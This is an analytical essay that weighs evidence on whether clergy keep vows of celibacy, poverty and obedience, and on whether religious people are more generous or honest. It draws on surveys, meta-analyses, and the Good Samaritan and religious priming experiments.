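Sipe's estimate of abuse was close despite his flawed sample, which makes him more credible as an observer but does little to confirm that half of priests were sexually active. Bishops sent abusers to the kind of hospital where he worked, and dioceses kept files on abuse that researchers could later count, but nobody kept comparable files on priests who had girlfriends.

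### Four women and two men

De Weger has described another method, which he calls the "iceberg", for estimating how many priests have sex with adults. It assumes that for every priest who abuses children, four are sexually involved with women and two with men. If no priest belongs to more than one group, the rate for the three groups together is seven times the rate of abuse.

| Share of priests who abuse minors | Involved with women (× 4) | Involved with men (× 2) | Total without overlap |
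|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (John Jay) | 16% | 8% | 28% |
| 6% (Sipe) | 24% | 12% | 42% |

An article in Pearls and Irritations quotes Sipe's claim that four times as many priests are involved with women, and twice as many with men, as with children. Applying those ratios to Australia's 7% gives 49%, close to Sipe's estimate that half of priests are sexually active. This does not independently confirm his estimate, because the ratios come from the same sample.

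The ratios don't closely match his own breakdown. If 20% of priests are involved with women, 15% with men and 6% with minors, the ratios should be about 3.3 and 2.5.

Overlap between the groups could make the totals much lower. If every priest who abused minors or had sex with men also had sex with women, the 28% would fall to 16% and the 42% to 24%. The figures also cover different periods. The John Jay study counted priests accused at any point in 52 years, while Sipe estimated what priests were doing at any one time, so multiplying the John Jay figure can't produce an estimate like Sipe's.

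More priests probably have sex with adults than abuse minors. According to the Pearls and Irritations article, the John Jay researchers reached the same conclusion. Those researchers did not establish that the ratio is seven to one, and de Weger himself told his audience that it is very difficult to know anything of substance about the numbers.

### Affairs and exploitation

Even an accurate count of priests who have sex with adults would combine very different kinds of conduct. For one study, de Weger recruited 23 women and 6 men who had experienced sexual misconduct by clergy as adults. Most were between 18 and their mid-20s when it began, and they had generally gone to the priest for spiritual guidance. Some priests told them that God meant them to be together. De Weger argues that this resembles a doctor having sex with a patient, and that calling it an affair hides the priest's power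 over someone who trusts him.

The participants volunteered after seeing invitations online and in Catholic magazines, so their accounts can't show how often priests exploit people. De Weger accepts that some relationships are different, such as one between a priest and a psychiatrist who meet socially and have roughly equal power. A priest in that relationship is breaking his promise and deceiving his parish, but he may not be exploiting his partner.

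Sipe's estimate doesn't cover nuns, and the distinction is especially important for them. A survey of how many nuns have had sexual contact would not show how many broke their vows, because a nun who was raped has not broken her vow of chastity. Wiering mentions allegations that priests raped nuns in India.

### What priests say about celibacy

Surveys avoid Sipe's reliance on patients, though they bring back the usual problems of self-report. The Los Angeles Times surveyed American priests in 2002, and the Austin Institute, a research organization in Texas, repeated many of the questions in late 2020 and early 2021. Regnerus, Vermurlen and Cranney (2024) compared the results in *Is Homosexuality in the Priesthood Diminishing?*

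Both surveys asked priests to choose one of four descriptions of celibacy's role in their lives:

1. It is not a problem, and they do not waver.
2. It takes time to achieve and is an ongoing journey.
3. It is a discipline they try to follow but do not always succeed in.
4. It is not relevant to their priesthood, and they do not observe it.

In 2002, 34% chose the first answer. The later survey used two mailing lists, and 41% chose that answer on one list and 45% on the other. Public Discourse reports that, among priests ordained in any period, no more than 2% said they did not observe celibacy.

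The averages that Regnerus and colleagues report give a rough upper limit on how many priests admitted to failing. They scored the answers from 1 to 4. On the first mailing list, 59% of priests did not choose answer 1. If they had all chosen answer 2, the average would have been 1.59 (0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 2). The actual average was 1.71, 0.12 higher. Compared with answer 2, each answer 3 adds one point to the total and each answer 4 adds two, so at most about 12% chose either. The same calculation gives at most 13% for the second list and 20% for 2002.

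These figures are far below Sipe's estimate of half, but the two aren't directly comparable because the surveys didn't ask what priests had done or how often. A priest with a long-term girlfriend could answer that celibacy is an ongoing journey, and one who masturbates twice a year could answer that he does not always succeed. Regnerus and colleagues say they would not have chosen the surveys' wording.

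Also, only 37% of the priests contacted in 2002 replied. Of those, 20% admitted failing to keep their promise. The share of all priests who were failing could be anywhere from about 7%, if everyone who didn't reply was keeping his promise, to about 70%, if none of them was. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule out Sipe's estimate. The later survey's response rate was probably below 10%, which leaves even more room for error.

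Priests ordained since 2001 were the most confident, with 55% saying that celibacy was not a problem and that they did not waver. The Church may have chosen more committed men, or men who disliked the rule may have stopped applying. But these priests had also been celibate for less time, and some may answer differently after 30 years of living alone.

Answers differed widely by sexual orientation. About half of the priests who called themselves heterosexual gave the first answer, compared with 24% of those who called themselves homosexual. Even among the homosexual priests, who reported the most difficulty, about three-quarters did not admit to failing; 21% said they did not always succeed and 3% said they did not observe celibacy.

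### Priests who leave

Surveys of working priests miss the men who found celibacy so hard that they resigned. The sociologist Dean Hoge estimated that 10% to 15% of new American priests in the 1990s left within five years, up from 8% to 12% in the 1980s, according to Religion News Service. His team surveyed 72 men who had left and 527 who were still active.

Among priests who had left, 47% said celibacy had been a great problem, compared with 8% of active priests. At these rates, if 12 of every 100 new priests resigned within five years, about 6 of them would have found celibacy a great problem, as would about 7 of the 88 who stayed. A survey of only the remaining priests would miss nearly half of those who struggled most with celibacy, making the promise look easier to keep than it was.

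Hoge's team sorted the men who resigned by their main reasons:

- Loneliness and falling in love with a woman (about 25%)
- Loneliness and a decision to give up celibacy (about 25%)
- Disillusionment with other priests or the hierarchy, along with feeling lonely or unappreciated (about 35%)
- Among gay priests, the wish for a lasting relationship they didn't have to hide (about 10%)

Celibacy was therefore central for roughly 60% of them. Given the resignation rate, that is between 6 and 9 of every 100 new priests, though a sample of 72 is too small for a precise estimate. Most of the reasons listed involve loneliness, and Hoge thought that seminaries, where students live in a close community, had prepared these men badly for living alone.

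Leaving openly is different from breaking the promise in secret. The Vatican can release a priest from his obligations, as it did for Sipe in 1970, and he is then free to marry in the Church. He hasn't kept his promise of lifelong celibacy, but he hasn't deceived anyone about how he lives. Some of the men who fell in love may have started a sexual relationship before they resigned. Others may have resigned because they were determined not to start one while serving as priests.

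Resignations are also evidence that the promise of celibacy affects behavior, and counting only broken vows leaves them out. A Catholic priest who falls in love and wants to marry usually has to give up his profession, and often his home, whereas a Protestant minister can marry and keep his job.

### Poverty, obedience and long life

Few researchers have tested whether monks and nuns keep their vows of poverty and obedience. Violations are hard to detect because monks and nuns can hide bank accounts, and superiors may avoid giving instructions they expect them to refuse. The best evidence is indirect and comes from a study of how long monks and nuns live.

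In *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (2003), the demographer Marc Luy studied why women outlive men by comparing more than 11,000 monks and nuns in Bavaria with the general German population between 1890 and 1995. Monks and nuns lead similar lives, so a gap in life expectancy between them is more likely to be biological. The gap between men and women in the general population grew considerably after the Second World War, while the gap between monks and nuns hardly changed and nuns kept only a slight advantage. Luy concluded that biology gives women at most about one extra year of life from young adulthood onward.

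The gap in lifespan between men and women is narrower in the cloister because monks outlive other men. They live about five years longer, according to *Why monks outlive other men* (Petrík, 2026), a report on the research. Nuns live about as long as other women, and Luy (2011), in *Sex differences in health and mortality*, listed their lack of any benefit as an open question. This study therefore doesn't support claims that convent life makes women live longer.

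Several features of a monk's daily life could explain the five years. His community sets times for sleep, work and study. He has no family to support and no dangerous industrial job, and other monks are likely to notice if he falls ill. But a monastic routine hasn't always protected men. Among 1,523 contemplative monks whose records cover 1900 to 1994, deaths were 25% above the expected number before the Second World War and 24% below it afterward.

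The most useful evidence on the vow of poverty comes from comparing monks with different levels of education. In the general population, people with more education and money live longer. Austrian men with a university degree live about seven years longer than those with only compulsory schooling, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Less educated monks do not die earlier* (2025). If monks share their housing, food and medical care, that gap should be much smaller in a monastery.

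In *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024) studied the records of 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. They compared padres, who had university degrees and often held senior positions, with brothers, who mostly had less education and worked as cooks, gardeners and gatekeepers. The two groups' survival did not differ significantly in any of the six birth cohorts. Among monks in the largest cohort, born between 1900 and 1919, who had died, the average age at death was 75.1 for brothers and 74.1 for padres.

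The result fits a community that shares what it has, and would be hard to explain if the padres had kept the good food and the doctor for themselves. But the records contain nothing about how the monks lived, and some cohorts were too small to reveal a modest gap. The oldest cohort had only 58 monks, and only 18 monks in the youngest had died.

Selection could also explain part of the monks' longer lives. Monasteries screened applicants for illness, and men who choose a cloister may have unusual self-discipline. Schmitz and colleagues argue that selection is unlikely to explain why brothers live as long as padres, because they see no reason why brothers would be more carefully selected. An earlier study found that monks' advantage over other men was mainly among the less educated. University-educated monks lived about as long as university-educated men outside, who already had most of what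 the monastery provides.

This evidence suggests that joining an order can change most of a man's day, but it doesn't show how well he keeps each vow. A monk could break his vow of chastity and still eat the same meals, keep the same hours and live to 80. Much of the change in his daily life may come from the institution. A monk with no salary doesn't have to decide each morning to be poor, and he gets up early partly because everyone else does.

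### The Thai monks of 2025

In July 2025, Thai police arrested a woman they accused of having sex with senior Buddhist monks and blackmailing them. The investigation began after the abbot of a well-known Bangkok temple suddenly left the monkhood. Police said that at least nine monks had been involved with her and that she had received about 385 million baht (nearly $12 million) over three years. They also said they had found tens of thousands of photographs and videos. Several abbots and other senior monks lost their monastic status.

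If the police account is right, the monks broke the rule that carries the heaviest penalty in their tradition. Investigators also asked whether some of the payments had come from temple funds. Monks are not supposed to handle money, but Thai temples receive large donations and abbots often control the accounts.

Nine cases can't show how many of Thailand's more than 200,000 monks keep the rules. These nine were found through a blackmail investigation, which would have missed any monk whose partner kept the affair secret. Most were also senior monks with access to money, which made them worth blackmailing. A young man who spends a few weeks in a village monastery has much less opportunity to break the same rules, and he can go home if he finds them too hard.

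## Are religious people more generous, helpful or honest?

Nearly every religion asks its ordinary members to be generous, helpful and honest, but it is harder to tell when they have broken these rules than when a monk has broken his vows. A man who gives $50 to a food bank may have done his duty or fallen far short of it, depending on his income and his religion's standards. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether religious people are more generous, helpful or honest than other people.

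The meta-analysis *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) pooled 701 results from almost 60 years of this research, covering 237 samples and 811,663 people. It also included harmful behavior, counting less of it as more prosocial. Overall, religiosity and prosocial behavior correlated at .13, about as strongly as taking antihistamines correlates with relief from a runny nose.

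The results varied widely, and how researchers measured behavior mattered most. Religiosity correlated at .15 with self-reported behavior but at only .06 with observed behavior. If 200 people were split in half by religiosity, then with a correlation of .15, 57 or 58 of the 100 more religious people would be in the more prosocial half, compared with 42 or 43 of the 100 less religious people. With a correlation of .06, it would be 53 compared with 47. The more cautious conversion gives 55 and 45 for self-reported behavior, and 52 and 48 for observed behavior.

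### Why do religious people look better in questionnaires?

Kelly and colleagues discuss three explanations for the gap. Experiments may miss much of the good that religious people do. Religious people may overrate their own goodness. Or people who like to look good may exaggerate both their goodness and their religiosity. All three could be true at once.

Experiments leave a lot out. Many use the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a sum to give to another. The recipient is usually an anonymous stranger who may not need the money, while much religious giving goes to people in need or to a community the giver knows well. But Kelly (2022), in *God Salience Increases Christians' Generosity to Both Ingroup and Outgroup Members*, points out that people who are generous in these games also tend to be generous elsewhere. In one study Kelly cites, by Axel Franzen and Sonja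 Pointner, people who gave more in a dictator game were more likely to return money that reached them in a misdirected letter.

Even a good experiment usually records one decision on one day, while a questionnaire can ask how a person usually behaves. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between two of their honesty tests was only about .23. If generosity is equally inconsistent, and religiosity correlates at .15 with how generous people generally are, it will correlate with a single generous act at only about .07 (.15 × √.23). This is close to the observed .06, so the gap between questionnaires and experiments could exist even if nobody exaggerated.

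There is good evidence, though, that people exaggerate. In eight studies in Germany, Britain and the United States, Christians overstated their knowledge more than nonbelievers did. They exaggerated most about Christianity, less about subjects such as humanitarian aid organizations, and least about subjects such as the stock market. Sedikides and Gebauer (2020) conclude in *Do Religious People Self-Enhance?* that Christians flatter themselves most about the qualities their religion values. That is a problem for research on generosity, which Christianity values highly. Not every study fits this pattern, however. In one, people rated themselves as less warm than the average person of their own religion.

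In an earlier meta-analysis, Sedikides and Gebauer found that religiosity was more strongly linked to social desirability bias in the United States than in Britain, and at Christian universities than at secular ones. Religious people therefore seem to exaggerate their good qualities most where religion is respected, so surveys from a country like the United States may make them look especially generous.

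Self-flattery in questionnaires is hard to correct for. Researchers try to detect it by asking about admirable but uncommon conduct, such as always being polite to disagreeable people. Someone who claims to be always polite may be exaggerating, or may really be unusually polite. Saroglou, in *Is Religion Not Prosocial at All?* (2012), reports that the link between religiosity and self-reported prosocial behavior shrinks when researchers adjust for these answers, but does not disappear. If some of the answers are true, the adjustment removes some real kindness along with the exaggeration.

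Polls about churchgoing suggest that people may also exaggerate how religious they are. Talmont-Kaminski and Wojcik (2017), in *Why Do You Believe in God?*, reexamined a large survey that had linked religion to empathy. They found that social desirability bias helped explain why people who reported more empathy also reported practicing their religion more often.

If some people exaggerate both how religious and how helpful they are, a survey can show a correlation where none exists. Suppose that praying daily has no connection with volunteering, and that 20 of every 100 people claim to do both because both sound good. Of the other 80, who answer truthfully, 20 do both, 20 only pray, 20 only volunteer and 20 do neither. Among the 60 who say they pray, 40 also say they volunteer, or 67%. Among the 40 who don't, 20 say they volunteer, or 50%. The correlation in the survey would be about .17,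 slightly higher than the .15 in the meta-analysis.

Nobody knows how much each explanation contributes. But exaggeration on questionnaires can't easily explain the small link between religiosity and observed behavior, such as giving money to strangers.

### Fifteen prompts in three days

Asking people about a specific hour instead of their general character can make self-reports more accurate. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) did this in *Morality in everyday life* with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Five times a day for three days, participants received a phone prompt asking whether, in the past hour, they had committed, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act.

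Religious and nonreligious people were equally likely to report committing moral acts, and equally likely to report committing immoral ones. But religious people felt more pride and gratitude after good deeds, and more guilt, embarrassment and disgust after bad ones, according to *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*, a University of Illinois Chicago summary of the research.

These were still self-reports, and participants could have hidden things they were ashamed of. But self-reports usually favor religious people, which makes the result more striking. Asking about the past hour may have made participants less likely to answer based on their identity, just as time diaries lowered estimates of churchgoing.

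The study could easily have missed a small difference, though, because a sample of 1,252 people gives only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a correlation of .06. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as immoral, so a devout man and his neighbor could behave identically but give different answers if only the devout man thought a white lie was worth reporting.

### The Good Samaritan experiment

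Psychologists can also stage an emergency and see who helps. In the Gospel of Luke, a priest and a Levite walk past a man robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to care for him. John Darley and Daniel Batson recreated the story with students at Princeton Theological Seminary, and published the results as *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973).

The students prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to give it. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was secretly working with the psychologists. Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. Students who were in more of a hurry helped less often.

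| What the student had been told | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| There were a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| It was time to go over | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| He was already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Of the 19 students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, 10 offered help, compared with 6 of the 21 who were going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. Darley and Batson concluded that the topic had made no significant difference. The groups were far too small to show that thinking about the parable doesn't make people kinder, though people often retell the experiment as proof of that. With the usual margin of error, the Good Samaritan topic could have done anything from reducing helping by about 5 percentage points to increasing it by more than 50.

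Darley and Batson also measured several kinds of religiosity, and none predicted who would stop to help. But with 40 people, a correlation must reach about .31 to be statistically significant, roughly five times the .06 Kelly and colleagues found for observed behavior. All the students were training for religious work, so the experiment can't show whether religious people help more than others. It provides better evidence that a deadline can keep committed believers from doing what they teach, although only ten of the students were late.

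### Nuns and dice

Researchers can test honesty by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. If a large group reports far more high numbers than chance would produce, some of its members almost certainly lied, although any one person who reported a high number may have been lucky.

In *Disadvantageous lies in individual decisions* (2013), Verena Utikal and Urs Fischbacher asked a small group of nuns to report die rolls that determined their pay. The nuns reported fewer high-paying rolls than chance would predict. Some had apparently lied in a way that cost them money, perhaps because they did not want to seem greedy. A few nuns can't represent believers in general, but their answers suggest that some people in experiments care more about looking honest than about being honest. Some could also care more about looking generous than about being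 generous.

In Kelly and colleagues' meta-analysis, religiosity predicted good behavior about as well as it predicted the absence of bad behavior, with at most a weak difference between the two. This gives little support to the idea that religion mainly stops people from doing wrong, or mainly inspires them to do good.

### Tithes and other gifts

Surveys of charitable giving show a larger difference between religious and nonreligious people than most experiments do. In *Religious Faith and Charitable Giving* (2003), Arthur Brooks used a survey of about 30,000 Americans from 2000. Among those who attended worship weekly or almost weekly, 91% said they had given money to charity in the past year, compared with 66% of those who rarely or never attended. For gifts to nonreligious causes alone, the figures were 71% and 61%.

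The gap fell from 25 percentage points to 10 when Brooks left out religious causes. Frequent attenders may be older or richer, and they may hear more appeals for money, since many churches pass a collection plate every week. The figures are also self-reported.

*Connected to Give* (2013), a national study of American donors, estimated that 41% of household donations went to congregations, 32% to other organizations with a religious identity, and 27% to organizations without one. *Does religious belief make you a better person?*, a Patheos blog post on the psychologist Luke Galen's work, accepts that gifts to religious organizations are generous, but argues that if religious people mostly give within their own group, they may be kinder mainly to people like themselves.

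Donors benefit partly from their own gifts to a congregation, which help pay the minister and heat the building they use. But the money may also stock a food pantry that serves the whole town, and surveys seldom record how the congregation spent it. Other religious charities, such as a Catholic hospital or a Protestant aid agency, may help people of any religion, so it would be wrong to count every gift to a religious organization as a gift to fellow believers.

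Tithing, or giving a tenth of one's income, is one of the few rules about generosity whose observance researchers can measure. Latter-day Saints must say they pay a full tithe to get a temple recommend, while many other churches encourage tithing without enforcing it. In *Passing the Plate* (2008), Christian Smith, Michael Emerson and Patricia Snell estimated that the median American Christian gave about $200 a year, just over 0.5 percent of after-tax income. So even if American churchgoers give more than their neighbors, most American Christians give far less than a tenth.

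### Galen's critique and the replies

In 2012, Galen reviewed the research and called the idea that religion makes people prosocial a fallacy. Chaves had earlier said much the same about expecting people's conduct to match their beliefs. According to Saroglou, Galen argued that people described themselves too favorably on questionnaires, and that friends who praised religious people might be repeating a stereotype.

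Galen also thought that many experiments failed to distinguish generosity from favoritism. American participants who aren't told who will receive their money may assume the recipient is Christian. Religious participants could then be favoring their own group without the researchers realizing it. *Who is generous and to whom*, a study of Christians, Muslims and atheists in four countries, also discusses this problem.

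Galen also objected to the choice of comparison group. Researchers often compare very religious people with everyone less religious, which puts a committed atheist who runs a humanist charity in the same group as a man who hasn't thought about religion for years. In *Atheism, Wellbeing, and the Wager* (2015), Galen argued that nonbelievers who belong to organized groups are about as prosocial as believers who do. If so, some of the apparent benefit of religion may come from belonging to a group.

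Saroglou agrees with many of Galen's cautions but thinks he went too far. Work colleagues and teachers, who are less likely than friends and relatives to know how religious someone is, have also rated religious people as more prosocial. *Prosocial Behavior and Religion* (Saroglou, Pichon and colleagues, 2005) found that religious students also responded less aggressively to imagined daily annoyances, a less obvious test than asking them how kind they are.

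Saroglou also describes an experiment in Belgium, where only 43% of people believed in God and participants had little reason to assume that a stranger was religious. As psychology students left a laboratory, an older student asked each of them to spend 30 minutes filling in a questionnaire for her thesis. Half agreed, and the more religious students were more likely to agree. But the students had answered questions about religion shortly before, which may have prompted some of them to help.

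Another of Saroglou's replies is less convincing. In a survey of about 43,000 people in 23 European countries, those who had studied teaching, personal care or medicine were more religious on average than those who had studied engineering or science. Saroglou takes this as a sign that religious people choose caring professions. But women are more likely than men both to be religious and to study teaching or nursing, so the pattern could exist even if religion didn't influence anyone's choice of career.

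He also asks why religious people would admit to treating some groups worse if they only wanted to look good. Some say they would be less willing to help a gay person or a single mother, even in an imaginary situation. This suggests that they aren't hiding everything, but people who disapprove of homosexuality may not think that refusing to help a gay person makes them look bad.

Myers (2012), in *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality*, asks whether giving and volunteering within one's own group should count as prosocial. They should if the question is whether religion changes everyday behavior. A woman who drives elderly members of her church to the hospital has still helped them, but this is much weaker evidence that religion makes her kind to strangers. Galen (2016), in *Big Gods*, makes a similar distinction and says other researchers have blurred it.

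The 2024 meta-analysis supports Galen's distrust of self-reports. But it found a small positive link with behavior that researchers observed directly, so his broader claim that belief and conduct don't correspond looks too strong.

### Dividing a sum of money

*Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024) looked only at the dictator game and found a larger difference. Across 39 experiments with 11,724 people, religious participants gave away an average of 33% of their money and nonreligious participants gave 29%. The difference is about 44 cents out of $10.

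These averages are hard to interpret because almost half of the people in the religious group were placed there because an experimenter had exposed them to a reminder of religion. In the 20 experiments that measured professed faith or attendance instead, the difference was 0.248 standard deviations, or a correlation of about .12, twice the .06 that Kelly and colleagues found for observed behavior in general.

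The two meta-analyses may not really disagree. Ruberto's margin of error covers correlations from about .02 to .23, which includes the other's estimate of .06. He also left out studies that compared more religious believers with less religious ones. Leaving those studies out would make the gap look larger if believers differ most from people with no religion.

Many of these experiments use students, but Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman (2014), in *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, studied 766 adults in Granada, Spain. Participants with no religion made more self-interested choices in the dictator game and in the ultimatum game, where the other person can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing.

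The broadest evidence comes from a survey of about 75,500 people in 71 countries. *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe* (Valencia Caicedo, Dohmen and Pondorfer, 2023) compared Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews and Muslims with nonreligious people in the same country. The religious people scored higher on altruism and trust after adjustment for age, sex, education and income. On a combined measure of prosocial attitudes, all five groups scored higher than nonreligious people, by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations depending on the religion.

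This gap is about as large as Ruberto's, but people in the survey only answered questions, such as how much of a windfall they would donate. Earlier experiments showed that answers to these questions help predict what people do with real money, though religious people could still exaggerate more than others.

The gap was also about twice as large in countries with weaker political institutions. Valencia Caicedo and colleagues suggest that religion encourages cooperation where the state does less to secure it. Another possibility, suggested by Sedikides and Gebauer's work, is that believers in those countries have more reason to describe themselves as generous, if religion is also more respected there.

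### Stickers and country codes

A 2015 study by the neuroscientist Jean Decety and colleagues, *The Negative Association between Religiousness and Children's Altruism across the World*, seemed to show that religion makes children less generous. The 1,170 children, aged 5 to 12 and from six countries, each received ten stickers and could give some to a schoolmate who would otherwise get none. Children from religious homes gave away fewer than children from nonreligious homes, and news organizations around the world reported the result.

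The analysis contained a mistake. Countries differ both in how religious they are and in how much their children share, so the researchers needed to compare children within each country. They had given each country a code number, such as 1 for the United States and 2 for Canada, but in their statistical model they treated the codes as quantities, as if Canada had twice as much of something as the United States, so the analysis did not properly remove the differences between countries.

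Combining data from different countries can make religious children look less generous even when religion makes no difference within any country. Suppose 80 of 100 children in one country come from religious families, and every child shares three stickers. In another country, 20 of 100 children come from religious families, and every child shares five. If researchers combine the two countries, religious children will share an average of 3.4 stickers and the others 4.6.

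In 2016, Azim Shariff and four colleagues reanalyzed the data from Decety and colleagues' paper. They found that most of the apparent effect of belonging to a religion came from differences between countries, especially low levels of sharing in Turkey and South Africa. Decety and colleagues retracted the paper in 2019.

After the mistake was corrected, children from very religious homes still seemed slightly less generous than those from moderately religious homes. But the data no longer supported the claim that Christian and Muslim children were less generous than children from nonreligious families.

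### Does the help reach outsiders?

Someone can favor fellow believers without treating outsiders badly. If a Christian gives $4 to other Christians and $3 to atheists, while an atheist gives everyone $3, the Christian has favored his own group but given outsiders as much as the atheist did. A study that compares only what Christians give to each group would not show this.

Religious people tend to favor people who share their religion. In six preregistered studies with 8,181 participants, Kelly found that people gave more to members of their own religion than to outsiders. Asking them to think about God raised giving to both groups by similar amounts. PsyPost describes three other experiments, with nearly 1,200 Americans, in which Christians offered more money to fellow Christians than to atheists when everyone knew each other's religion. Atheists showed no such bias, perhaps to avoid confirming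 a stereotype that atheists are immoral.

Other studies give less clear evidence of a preference for insiders. *Helping Across Boundaries*, a 2025 paper on ultra-Orthodox Jews, describes the preference in the 2024 meta-analysis as moderate. It also mentions a field experiment in China in which Muslims favored their own group but Christians and Buddhists showed no clear preference.

Most of this research looks at how people treat strangers when small sums of money are involved. Chvaja, Spake and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal religiosity and social support to mothers*, instead asked mothers around Pittsburgh which people had helped them during the past year. More religious mothers received more frequent help with housework from Christian helpers, but not from nonreligious ones. The study found no such pattern for emotional support.

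Chvaja and colleagues conclude that religion encourages help mainly between people who share it. But about 93% of the people who helped with housework were husbands or other relatives, so the study is better evidence of how religious families share chores than of how members of a congregation treat each other.

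## Do reminders of God change what people do?

Religious people may give slightly more to strangers because of their religion, or because generous people are more likely to be religious. Experimenters have tried to find out which by reminding some people of religion, a technique called religious priming, and then comparing them with people who weren't reminded.

Priming experiments seemed to solve the problem of selection, because experimenters randomly assign people to get the reminder or not. People who feel guilty easily might be drawn to both religion and giving, for instance, but roughly equal numbers of them should end up in each group. Experimenters can also watch what people do with real money, so it doesn't matter whether religious people exaggerate on questionnaires.

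### Ten scrambled sentences

The best-known priming experiments come from a 2007 paper by Shariff and Norenzayan, *God Is Watching You*. In the first experiment, half of 50 Canadian students unscrambled ten sentences. For each one, they dropped one of five jumbled words and put the other four in order, so that "felt she eradicate spirit the" became "she felt the spirit". Five of the ten sentences contained a religious word: spirit, divine, God, sacred or prophet. The other students did not do the word task.

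Each student then played the dictator game alone in a closed room with ten one-dollar coins. They could keep as many as they liked and leave the rest for a stranger who would never learn who they were.

The second experiment split 75 adults from Vancouver, with an average age of 44, into three groups of 25. This time the comparison group also unscrambled neutral sentences, in case the word task itself made people more generous.

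| | Average left for the stranger | Left nothing | Left exactly $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no word task | $1.84 | 36% | 12% |
| First experiment, religious words | $4.22 | 16% | 52% |
| Second experiment, neutral words | $2.56 | 40% | 28% |
| Second experiment, religious words | $4.56 | 12% | 44% |

The third group in Vancouver unscrambled sentences containing the words civic, jury, court, police and contract. They left an average of $4.44, almost as much as the people who saw religious words. So even at face value, the experiment doesn't show that reminders of religion make people more generous than reminders of civic institutions do.

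The effects were also suspiciously large. In the first experiment, the correlation between seeing religious words and giving works out to about .47, slightly higher than the .44 Funder and Ozer report for height and weight among American adults. Students who saw religious words left an extra $2.38, more than five times the gap Ruberto found between religious and nonreligious people in dictator games, and it is hard to believe that seeing five religious words could affect giving so much more than being religious does.

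Small samples can easily produce such results. With only 25 people in each group, the true difference in the second experiment could have been from about 40 cents to $3.60. The results for atheists were also inconsistent. In the first experiment, the religious words raised atheists' giving more than believers', though only 19 atheists took part. In the second, which used a stricter definition of atheism, the words had no significant effect on atheists.

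Shariff and Norenzayan offered two explanations. Religious words might make people feel watched, even when they are alone. To support this idea, they cited an earlier experiment in which students cheated less after hearing that a dead graduate student's ghost haunted the testing room. Alternatively, people might associate God with charity and act on the association without thinking about it.

To support the second explanation, they cited a famous experiment in which students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words about old age. In 2012, other psychologists repeated that experiment with automatic timers and could not reproduce the result. By then, many psychologists had begun to doubt that hidden words could change behavior so easily.

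### Hidden and open reminders

Experimenters have reminded people of religion in four main ways:

- A subliminal prime flashes a religious word on a screen too briefly for people to notice it.
- An implicit prime puts religious words in plain sight but disguises their purpose, as the scrambled sentences did.
- An explicit prime openly asks people to think, read or write about religion.
- A contextual prime uses people's surroundings, such as a church building or a call to prayer.

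People who don't notice a reminder are unlikely to change their behavior to please the experimenter, but the reminder may also be too weak to affect them. An explicit prime gets people thinking about religion, but some may guess that the experimenter expects them to be generous. A contextual prime, such as walking past a church, is closer to ordinary life. But people who choose to walk past a church may differ from people who don't, so selection can bias the comparison unless the experimenter assigns people to locations.

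### A replication with 650 people

Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated the scrambled-sentence experiment with 650 people, after preregistering their methods. People who saw neutral words gave an average of $4.49 and people who saw religious words gave $4.28, according to *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018). The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the expected effect.

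Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the participants were too generous for a fair test. Even those who saw neutral words gave away about 45% of their money, compared with 14% to 33% in earlier experiments. If religious words make selfish people fair, they may have no effect on people who already give away nearly half.

The objection is reasonable but can't fully explain the result. The amounts people gave varied widely around the average, so a fair number must have kept most of the money. Religious words could still have made those people more generous.

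FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists both this attempt and a 2017 attempt with Japanese students as failures. The Japanese researchers suggested that words drawn from Western Christianity may have meant too little to their students, so their study is weaker evidence against the original result than the other attempt.

### Ninety-three studies and two corrections

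In 2016, Shariff and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 93 priming studies with 11,653 participants. They concluded that religious priming affects believers but has no reliable effect on nonbelievers. Explicit and contextual primes also seemed to work better than hidden ones.

Many of these studies measured something other than prosocial behavior. In the 25 experiments that did measure it, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations. The researchers' correction for publication bias lowered this to 0.18, equivalent to a correlation of about .09. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.32.

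If the true effect is 0.18, an experiment the size of the one in Vancouver would have less than one chance in ten of detecting it. With 25 people in each group, the measured difference has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, so a significant positive result would be at least three times too large. If journals mostly published such results, the average published effect would be far too high.

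Michiel van Elk and colleagues reanalyzed the data from this meta-analysis using two other corrections for publication bias. With PET-PEESE, the estimated effect of priming was about zero across all the studies. For the prosocial experiments alone, it was slightly negative, but that could easily have been due to chance. With Bayesian bias correction, they found very strong evidence that priming works, with an effect of around 0.3 across all the studies.

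PET-PEESE compares the results of small and large studies. Suppose experiments with 50 people find an average effect of 0.6, those with 200 find 0.3, and those with 800 find 0.15. Each time the sample quadruples, the margin of error halves, and in this example so does the effect. If the pattern continued, a study with no margin of error would find an effect of zero. The priming studies roughly followed this pattern, and the largest ones found effects close to zero.

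This method assumes that small studies find larger effects only because their disappointing results went unpublished. But an experimenter who meets 50 people in person may hold their attention better than one who sends a task to 800 people online. If that attention makes the effect larger, the correction would remove part of a real effect.

Bayesian bias correction instead allows for several ways results might go missing. For example, journals might publish no null results, or only some of them. The method calculates how well each possibility fits the published results, both with and without a real effect, and then averages the answers.

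This version of the method assumes that every study measures the same true effect, which is unlikely when some experimenters hid religious words in sentences and others took people to a church. Neither method reliably detects whether researchers kept adding participants until a result became significant or reported only the measures that showed an effect.

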